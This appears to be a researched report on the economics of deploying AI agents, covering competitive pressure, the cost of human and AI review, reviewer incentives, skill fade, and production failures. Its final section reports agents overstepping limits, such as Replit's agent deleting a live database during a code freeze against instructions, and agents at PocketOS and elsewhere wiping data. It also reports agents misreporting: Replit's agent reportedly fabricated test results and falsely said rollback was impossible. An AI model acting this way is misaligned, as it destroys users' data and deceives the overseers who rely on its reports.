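The participants still chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

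The other player's last move was a much better predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. Falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the effect depended on what the participant had done in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and they caution that the data don't show cause and effect. The finding that people copy their rivals seems more trustworthy, since it held up in each analysis and resembles what people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

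In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 model records with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%, while GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

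Players with similar averages can play very differently. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is arguably more sensible than what the people did. People varied much more from one player to the next than most of the models did. The models were also easily swayed by how the prompt described their company's executive. When Pham and colleagues changed the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A firm that asked a model whether to rush might therefore get an answer that depended mostly on how the firm had described its own appetite for risk.

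It is also unclear how well models understand such games. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. This model was not one of the seven, so the result doesn't show that those models were confused. Still, a legal move is weak evidence that a model has understood the race.

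Neither experiment involved managers with real customers, and in both, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiments support the modest claim that a competitor's risk-taking tends to spread, at least among people.

### What pushes real firms

There is less direct evidence about why companies deploy AI when they do. IDC's *From risk to reward* (2025), an article by an analyst at the market-research company, says that pressure from boards and competitors led chief information officers to deploy generative AI before they had thorough processes for dealing with inaccurate results. This is almost exactly the rush-or-wait problem, but IDC gives no figures, and the claim concerns the first wave of generative AI applications rather than agents. IDC also sells research and advice on this market.

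Executives sometimes mention competitors when they explain layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He evidently expected other firms to automate, but that doesn't mean he cut jobs because of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also say that competitive pressure speeds up AI adoption, citing a 2025 study by Li, Huang and Shi. By their own description, however, the study concerned public pressure rather than competition, since it found that firms invested in AI automation when their labor practices came under scrutiny.

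Management can pass competitive pressure on to employees, as Amazon did by setting targets for how much its engineers should use AI.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk to rate 24 risks over several rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organizations and governments took no additional measures, and at no more than 10% with practical countermeasures. These are opinions about developers and governments, though, and are only weak evidence about a retailer or an insurer that buys an agent.

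The evidence makes it plausible that competition leads firms to automate sooner, but none of it measures how much sooner. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar firms that face different amounts of competition and record when each deployed agents and which controls it had at the time. They would also have to separate the effect of rivals from that of boards and investors, who may demand AI projects even in a company with no serious competitor.

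### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, although the first version of the rush-or-wait game predicts that no firm will wait. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing stronger models to work such as alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

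*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

By delaying six weeks, Anthropic may lose much of its position relative to its rivals but do little for safety, because the rivals keep working and the industry as a whole would reach dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time. Gan's model implies the same result when a single lab delays. The delay may achieve more if other AI companies do the same, which Gangwar reports Anthropic wants.

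The case shows that a firm in a close race can choose to wait, but not why Anthropic did. Anthropic may expect a failure to do it serious harm, as in the second version of the game, or it may care more than most companies about harm to others. It delayed the training of a future model but kept selling its current ones, so the decision gave its customers no reason to slow down their own use of agents.

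### When it pays to go second

A shop that waits while its competitor rushes can learn from what goes wrong, which the rush-or-wait game leaves out. Suppose these lessons are worth 3, so the waiting shop earns 8 instead of 5. A now prefers to wait if B rushes, earning 8 rather than 7, but still prefers to rush and earn 12 if B waits. One shop will probably go first and the other follow, and together they will earn 20, the same as if both had waited. Some firms' haste may therefore be useful, because somebody has to discover how agents fail. The risk is that both shops rush, each trying to be the one that earns 12.

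Letting competitors go first is probably easier for firms that buy agents than for firms that build the underlying models. A firm that waits six months can buy the same model as its competitor, often at a lower price, and may be able to hire people who have already made the mistakes elsewhere. Gan finds something similar among AI developers. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow down to the pace set by the common rule. Firms gain most from going first when the lead lasts, for example because customers find it hard to switch.

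Competition can also reward firms for being reliable. IDC argues that good governance doesn't slow companies down, because managers who trust their agents are willing to give them more important work. The article offers no data for this either, but the reasoning is sensible. A shop that knows its agent's failure rate can safely automate refunds that a more careless competitor should still check by hand. IDC also predicts that by 2030 up to 20% of the largest companies will face lawsuits, fines or the dismissal of their chief information officer after poorly governed agents cause serious disruptions. Executives who believe this have a personal reason not to rush.

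The size of this reward depends on what customers can see. They notice lower prices and instant replies right away, but they usually can't tell a shop that has tested its refund agent thoroughly from one that has been lucky so far. Until something goes wrong, the only financial difference between the two shops' agents is that the first shop has paid for testing.

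## Why checking agents' work falls behind

Careful checking costs money long before it prevents a visible failure, and the cost grows with the amount of work agents do. The shop can start more copies of its support agent within minutes, but it has to find and train each new reviewer. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on a ticket, each check costs $1.50. Reviewing 2,000 tickets a month takes 100 hours, while reviewing 20,000 takes 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees.

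Cheaper agents also make review look more expensive. When the agent costs 80 cents per ticket, review is 65% of what the shop spends on each automated ticket. If the agent's cost falls to 20 cents, review is 88%, so a manager looking for savings will notice review first.

By early 2026, AI was generating about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, according to figures from its chief executive cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). Google's engineers approve this code, but an approval doesn't show how closely the engineer read it.

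### Two costs and four kinds of task

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain the imbalance with two costs. They rank all tasks by how hard they are to automate, from *i* = 0 for the easiest to *i* = 1 for the hardest. An agent can do task *i* at this cost:

*cost to automate = i / K*

*K* is the scale of automation, which combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. A person can check the result at this cost:

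*cost to check = w × t / S*

Here *w* is the wage, *t* is the time it takes to see how the work turns out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. The time *t* is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

A firm gains by automating a task if the agent costs less than the wage *w*. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

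| Zone | Is an agent cheaper? | Is checking affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Refunding a water bottle, which a reviewer can compare with the order |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing software that passes every test but may hide a security flaw |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a jammed conveyor belt in the warehouse |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a business partner for the next ten years |

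To illustrate how the zones change, suppose the wage is 1, the checking budget is 0.5, and *t* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, regardless of how hard the task is to automate.

| | Agent is cheaper | Of which affordable to check | Of which too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0.4, *S* = 2 | 40% of tasks | 20% | 20% |
| *K* doubles to 0.8 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| *S* then falls to 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 50% |

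Doubling the scale of automation doubles both the work that agents can do safely and the work that they can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. If reviewers then lose a quarter of their experience, some of the safe work also becomes too expensive to check, even though the agents have not changed.

A firm has three options for a task in the runaway risk zone. It can leave the task to an employee and give up the saving, spend more on checking than it thinks checking is worth, or deploy the agent unchecked. Catalini and colleagues argue that the last option is rational for a firm that expects its own losses from failures to be smaller than the cost of checking, even if other people's losses bring the total above that cost. Making the firm legally liable for other people's losses would raise *B*. The saving also arrives immediately, while a failure may take years to appear. In the meantime,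 the agent may do well on everything the firm measures. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor that raises students' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers.

Hiring better reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but charges three times the wage, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen in the most difficult work, where the few qualified experts can demand very high wages.

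The formula for checking probably exaggerates the problem for slow tasks, because it counts the wage for the whole of *t*. A partner who approves an investment doesn't spend the next five years reviewing it. Catalini and colleagues reply that the partner remains responsible for the outcome all that time. That is a real burden, but a firm can still learn a lot on the first day by reading the contract or testing the code. The paper also doesn't estimate *K*, *S* or *B*, so we can't use it to work out how much of today's work is in the runaway risk zone. It argues more convincingly that experience takes years to build, while a firm can buy computing power this year.

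### When review stops paying for itself

Support tickets are in the safe industrial zone, but even there the case for review gets weaker as agents improve. Review is worth its cost only if

*failure rate × catch rate × loss per failure > cost of review*

The shop's reviewers catch 70% of failures, and each failure costs $90, so reviewing a ticket that would fail prevents an average loss of $63. A $1.50 review therefore breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.4%, a little below the original 3%. If a new model cuts the failure rate to 1%, review prevents only 63 cents of expected loss per ticket, and the shop saves 87 cents per ticket by dropping review.

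On 20,000 tickets a month, the shop would save $30,000 on review and let through another 140 failures, which would cost it $12,600. Many firms check work that isn't worth checking, and cutting review is sensible here if the shop knows its failure rate and a typical failure really costs about $90.

The decision can be badly wrong if a few failures cost much more than the rest. Suppose the agent makes a $20,000 mistake on one ticket in 10,000, such as sending customer records to a stranger. This adds $2.00 to the expected loss per ticket. If reviewers catch 70% of these failures too, review prevents another $1.40 in losses per ticket, for a total of $2.03, and is again worth its $1.50 cost.

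The shop may not know this risk exists. At 2,000 tickets a month, it has a 55% chance of getting through its first three months without such a failure. It would need about 15 months without one to conclude, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 tickets. If it drops review before then, it also stops collecting most of its data on how often the agent fails.

Reviewing a random sample would preserve some of that data at a fraction of the cost. The shop could also keep reviewing the tickets with the most at stake. At a failure rate of 1%, a review breaks even when the possible loss is about $214, so the shop might check only refunds above that amount. But this rule would not have caught the stranger with the customer records, because that ticket could have started as a question about a $12 bottle.

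### Paying people to look for rare errors

The catch rate depends on how carefully reviewers check, though the calculation treats it as fixed. Reviewers have less reason to check carefully when the agent is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that as AI errors become rarer, a firm has to pay people more to stay alert to them.

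Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 70% of errors, while approving a ticket unread costs nothing and catches none. The shop can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for every ticket that turns out to be right. The reviewer's effort affects that bonus only when the agent has made an error. Careful checking is therefore worth the reviewer's trouble only if

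*bonus × error rate × 70% ≥ $0.50*

If the agent gets 10% of tickets wrong, a bonus of $7.14 is enough, but at 1% the bonus has to be $71.43. The reviewer collects it on nearly every ticket, including all those the agent got right unaided. The shop would pay over $71 to check a ticket that an employee could handle for $6.00.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Spot checks on ordinary tickets don't solve this, and neither do bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. Any pay that depends only on accuracy must grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. For more complicated schemes, though, the paper proves only that pay must grow at least with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a reviewer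 who doesn't mind risk, that minimum doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1%. The tenfold increase therefore applies to simple bonuses, and a cleverer scheme might cost less.

The proofs also assume that pay can't be negative. If the shop could fine a reviewer $71.43 for each missed error, a careful reviewer would lose an average of about 21 cents per ticket at the 1% error rate, and a slightly higher salary would cover it. Most employers can't impose such fines, but they can dismiss people, and the fear of losing a good job probably keeps many reviewers more careful than the model predicts. Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms alone will keep reviewers careful when the AI rarely fails.

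As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The firm gives the reviewer some wrong outputs for which it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If the shop plants errors in 5% of tickets, a bonus of $14.29 per catch makes careful checking worthwhile. The reviewer earns the bonus on 3.5% of tickets, so it costs the shop an average of 50 cents per ticket, which is what the effort is worth. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own error rate, so the cost is the same whether that rate is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

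The planted errors have to look like the agent's real ones, or reviewers will learn to find only the plants. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs, reusing real mistakes that were already corrected, or mixing the two. In a live system, the shop would also have to stop a planted refund from reaching a customer if the reviewer missed it.

Tests of the idea are encouraging, but they used simulated human reviewers. On data from a US post-election survey and a study of proteins, the method reached a given statistical precision for about 80% and 70% less money, respectively, than the alternatives. The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the tests show that the mathematics works but not whether bored employees would behave the same way.

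Another approach, which Knowledge at Wharton suggests, is to choose AI systems with predictable weaknesses. Suppose one support agent gets 1% of all tickets wrong at random. Another gets 10% of exchanges wrong and almost nothing else, and exchanges make up a tenth of tickets. Both fail about equally often, but with the second agent the shop can limit its review to exchanges, where each $1.50 check prevents an average of $6.30 in losses. Firms may also respond in less helpful ways, such as delaying a better system, choosing a less reliable one that keeps reviewers alert, or giving up oversight and accepting occasional failures.

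### What reviewers actually do

Reviewers may accept an AI's answer even when they know they could do better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational. A person who can either accept the AI's answer or work one out should accept it whenever

*AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − (cost of effort / stakes)*

The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. For example, a person might be right 90% of the time, earn 6 pence for a right answer, lose nothing for a wrong one, and be willing to give up a penny to avoid the effort. That person should defer to an AI that is right only 74% of the time.

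Holstein and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 180 people each classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. The AI was better than people at ten of the images, people were better at another ten, and they were about equal on the rest. Each person could earn up to £1.80, but the researchers divided the money differently in each of three groups.

| Group | For a right answer | Extra for a right answer without accepting the AI's | Result |
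|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None | Standard conditions, for comparison |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | People chased the bonus at the expense of accuracy |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was unsure | Less overreliance and better results |

The fixed bonus result is a warning for firms that plan to reward reviewers for disagreeing with the agent. The targeted bonus worked because it directed effort to the images where the AI was likely to be wrong. That approach requires an AI with reliable confidence estimates. The AI in this experiment also did worse than people on a third of the images, and reviewers of a mature support agent would have far fewer chances to improve on its answers.

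An AI's wrong answer can also mislead the person checking it. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. If the shop measured its 70% catch rate by giving reviewers tickets without the agent's proposed answer, the real rate could be lower.

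People may also misjudge how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. If they judge the AI correctly, a better AI always helps. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too fast, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement. People can overrate AI. In a 2025 experiment cited in the paper and run by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Today's tools are much better, so the 19% is out of date, but people may still find it hard to tell how much the tools help.

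Survey data offer some evidence that checking falls behind in ordinary programming work. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. It found that 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared code). Sonar's *AI coding trust gap* adds that 38% found AI code harder to review than a colleague's. Sonar also reports that the developers estimated AI had generated or helped with 42% of the code they committed.

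Sonar has an obvious interest in these results, and "always" is a demanding standard. The 52% includes developers who once skipped checking a one-line change as well as those who never check. Colleagues and automated tests may also examine committed code, so the survey doesn't show that half of all AI code reaches production unchecked, but it does suggest that distrust isn't enough to make people check. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much latitude. If he is right, competition affects how carefully firms check as well as how early they automate.

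### Skill fades when agents do the work

Even an attentive reviewer has to recognize a mistake, and people learn to do this partly by doing the work themselves. Bauer, building on a model by Singh and colleagues, calculates how much practice keeps a person's skill from declining:

*h = γ / (φπ + γ)*

Here *h* is the share of cases that an employee has to work through actively, and *π* is the share on which the AI fails. Working through a failure builds skill at the rate *φ*, and skill fades at the rate *γ* when the employee isn't engaged. The formula comes from setting the skill gained, *φπh*, equal to the skill lost, *γ*(1 − *h*). With *φ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.01, it gives these results:

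| AI failure rate | Share of cases to work through |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

As the agent improves, the firm has to give more of the work back to people so that they stay able to step in, which is roughly the opposite of why it bought the agent. Bauer's own estimates for five occupations are higher still, from 75% for auditing to 92% for radiology.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. An employee who handles a return from start to finish surely learns something even if the agent would have got it right. Bauer considers this possibility too. If people learn a tenth as much from a correct case as from a failure, the required practice in the example rises only from 5% to about 8% as failures fall from 10% to 1%. If they learn half as much, it stays at about 2%. The effect remains, but a firm could easily manage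 it. Bauer cites the mammogram experiment as a reason to expect the true ratio to be low, and considers it the most important number for researchers to measure.

The planted errors that keep reviewers attentive might also keep them skilled. If the shop plants errors in 5% of tickets, a reviewer sees failures in about 6% of them instead of 1%. In Bauer's original formula, the required practice then falls from 50% to about 14%, if reviewers learn as much from a planted error as from a real one.

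Some evidence suggests that people's skills fade when they rely on AI. An observational study by Budzyń and colleagues found that after several clinics introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code on their own.

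Pilots have had this problem for longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they landed manually than total experience. US rules require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Such rules guarantee practice but don't directly measure whether a person could spot a particular error unaided.

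Gan and Gan also model an organization in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. They compare a weaker checker with a better one, and in each case the organization chooses how much human practice to pay for.

| | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

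With the better checker, the organization stops paying for routine practice, because people add little while the checker works. It foresees that staff will lose skill, but its total expected cost is still lower. If it promises regulators or customers that its staff can take over in an emergency, however, they would no longer have the skill to do so. For about 15% more than its lowest possible cost, the organization could guarantee that people detect at least half of the errors during any breakdown.

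Training that starts after the checker breaks comes too late for the decisions people have to make that week. If training takes four months to work and people lose 10% of their skill each month, the organization needs to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it wants to keep. In the meantime, its staff can catch more errors by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's example, flagging 20% of correct work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of the breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%, but someone then has to investigate the false alarms.

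The loss of junior work may matter more in the long run. In Catalini and colleagues' model, experience (*S*) eventually settles at a level proportional to the routine work and simulated practice that people do. If agents take over half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, *S* halves and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Simulations could replace the lost experience, and AI may make them cheaper and more realistic.

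A firm may still hesitate to pay for practice, because the employee can take the skill to a competitor. Singh and colleagues find that this risk usually weakens the firm's reason to invest, as economists have long argued, but can also strengthen it. When firms can't compete on pay, a job that keeps people's skills up may attract the best workers. Firms would then tend to give the practice to workers who are already good, though the least skilled would gain most from it as a backup.

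### When AI checks AI

Firms can avoid many of these problems by having a second AI system do the checking. They don't have to pay it a bonus to keep reading tickets after the first several thousand, and its price falls along with the agent's. Catalini and colleagues write its cost as *ξ/K*, where *ξ* is the amount of computing a check needs. If the shop could buy AI checks that cost 10 cents each and caught 70% of failures, checking would be worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.16%, compared with 2.4% for a human reviewer.

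The checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread the refund policy in the same way, the checker will approve the wrong refund. Adding more checkers doesn't help much if they all misread it too. Three checkers that each catch 70% of errors would together miss only 2.7% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 30% if they all missed the same ones. In the second case, a shop that had assumed the mistakes were unrelated would let through about eleven times as many errors as it expected.

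Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence and assume the effect is very large, but don't measure it. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, which shows that AI checkers can be too lenient. The result doesn't show how much of that leniency came from blind spots the judge shared with the agent.

Even an AI checker that caught only 30% of failures could be worth having. At a failure rate of 1%, each 10-cent check would still prevent an average of 27 cents of loss. The danger is dropping human review because of a catch rate that nobody has measured. The shop can measure it by planting errors for the AI checker too, and by having people review a sample of the work it approved. A checker from a different AI company might share fewer of the agent's blind spots, although companies train their models on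 much of the same text.

Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that AI-generated code may overwhelm human testers, who will then turn to AI for help. He recommends using traditional tests as well. These apply fixed rules, so they won't repeat a language model's errors of judgement, but they can fail in other ways. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile into a working program even when the scanner meant to check it has failed. A firm could then put the code into production without noticing that it hadn't been checked.

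Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking has become cheaper. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a conventional program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the previous ones. It doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or whether anyone understands it. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, *t* falls almost to zero, and the reviewer's experience hardly matters. The proof checker contains no language model, so it doesn't share the AI's blind spots.

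The same method works for some properties of software. The shop could have an agent prove that its refund function never pays out more than the customer paid, and could then stop checking refunds for that error. A person would still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what the shop meant. The proof also wouldn't show that the customer was entitled to a refund, because that depends on what she wrote, what the policy is meant to cover and whether the bottle leaked. The shop brought in an agent for this part of the work because nobody could write exact rules for it, and a proof checker needs exact rules.

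## How agents fail in production and what the failures cost

When an agent's mistake gets past every check, the cost depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the damage. An online shop might lose $12 if its agent refunds the wrong bottle, but if the agent also maintains the shop's software, one wrong command could close the shop for a day.

### How a small error grows

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the task, it completes about 61% of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰) and about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰).

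This is too pessimistic for most real work because it assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A coding agent, for example, runs tests, reads the error message and tries again. The table shows what happens to the 50-step task if the agent repairs some of its errors before they do harm.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | 50-step tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 50% | 78% |
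| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% |

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks. If the agent gets 0.1% of steps wrong in half of its tasks and 1.9% in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 67% of the tasks even without fixing any errors. Many wrong steps, such as opening the wrong file, only waste a few seconds. A firm therefore learns more by testing whole tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does, than by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

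However, an agent fixes only the mistakes that it notices and can reverse. The failures that remain either look like success or do permanent damage, so they probably cost more on average than the ones it fixes.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a failure from September 2026. A developer gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten jobs went well. In the last, the test copy contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore them. The evidence for this is the developer's own Reddit post, where many readers replied that anyone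 with so many valuable files should have kept a copy elsewhere.

An agent can do this kind of damage only if it has access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, with or without AI. An overly broad permission may cause no trouble for years because the people who hold it seldom use it, but agents take many more actions. If one action in 10,000 uses such a permission harmfully, a person who takes 50 actions a day will do so about once every 200 days, and an agent that takes 5,000 will do so about every two days.

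Attempts to fix one problem sometimes cause another. In December 2021, an automated program that Amazon had designed to make its network more reliable, and that didn't involve a language model, made many of its systems behave unexpectedly. According to Fortune (2021), this set off a surge of network activity that cut customers off from some of Amazon's cloud services and disrupted Netflix and Disney's theme parks. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, a Romanian news article, points out that an agent could cause similar trouble by reversing a faulty update. If an update to an online shop's checkout also changed the shop's database, the older version may be unable to read the new records, and a checkout that sometimes crashed would stop working entirely.

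### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from users' descriptions, when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent did this during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent reportedly also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's business community.

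The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation said that its rollback covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that he could have restored. Firms should test their recovery process beforehand and not rely on an agent's description of it, particularly just after the agent has broken something.

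When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked". This explains very little, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation when he said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025).

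Nine months later, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to April 24, 2026. Founder Jer Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent used a root API token, a digital key with very broad powers.

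With that key, the agent needed only one command to delete PocketOS's database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, accepted the command and deleted the backups too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also lists significant data loss and disruption for PocketOS's customers.

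Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, which seems fair. The agent made the first mistake, but a key limited to the test system would have stopped it, and a backup that the same command couldn't delete would have allowed a much quicker recovery. PocketOS had some responsibility too, since a firm chooses where it keeps its backups. A better model might have avoided this command, but a limited key or a separate backup would also have protected PocketOS from a careless employee.

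### Amazon's outages and its targets for AI use

Amazon was pressing its engineers to work faster with AI well before its outages made the news. Jacobs, in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, relays a May 2025 New York Times report in which engineers described higher expectations and shorter deadlines. Some teams had to deliver the same amount of code with half as many developers. Chief executive Andy Jassy had told shareholders that Amazon needed to move faster to keep competitors from gaining ground. The company also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. Managers tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

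In mid-December 2025, a service that shows AWS customers their spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on February 19, 2026, that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, engineers had let Kiro change the system without human intervention, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment.

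Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon didn't confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon's retail website had much larger problems in March. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. Kotak Neo, an Indian brokerage's news page, cites internal data showing about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, some shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon blamed a software deployment. Amazon reportedly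 lost another 6.3 million orders in this outage (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

These were two of four high-severity incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes the briefing document for a meeting about them on March 10. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon and the press disagree on several points:

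| Question | Press reports, based on employees and internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer's role had the wrong permissions |
| Did an AI tool contribute to a second AWS outage? | Yes, Amazon Q Developer, some months earlier | No second event affected AWS |
| Did AI cause the March outages? | An early briefing listed AI-assisted changes as a factor | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
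| Did Amazon add approval rules for AI-assisted code? | Yes, junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval | No |

Both accounts of the December outage may be right. The permissions were too broad, and an agent used them in a way that an engineer probably wouldn't have. Calling the outage user error identifies the control that failed, but it doesn't show that an engineer working without an agent would have caused it too.

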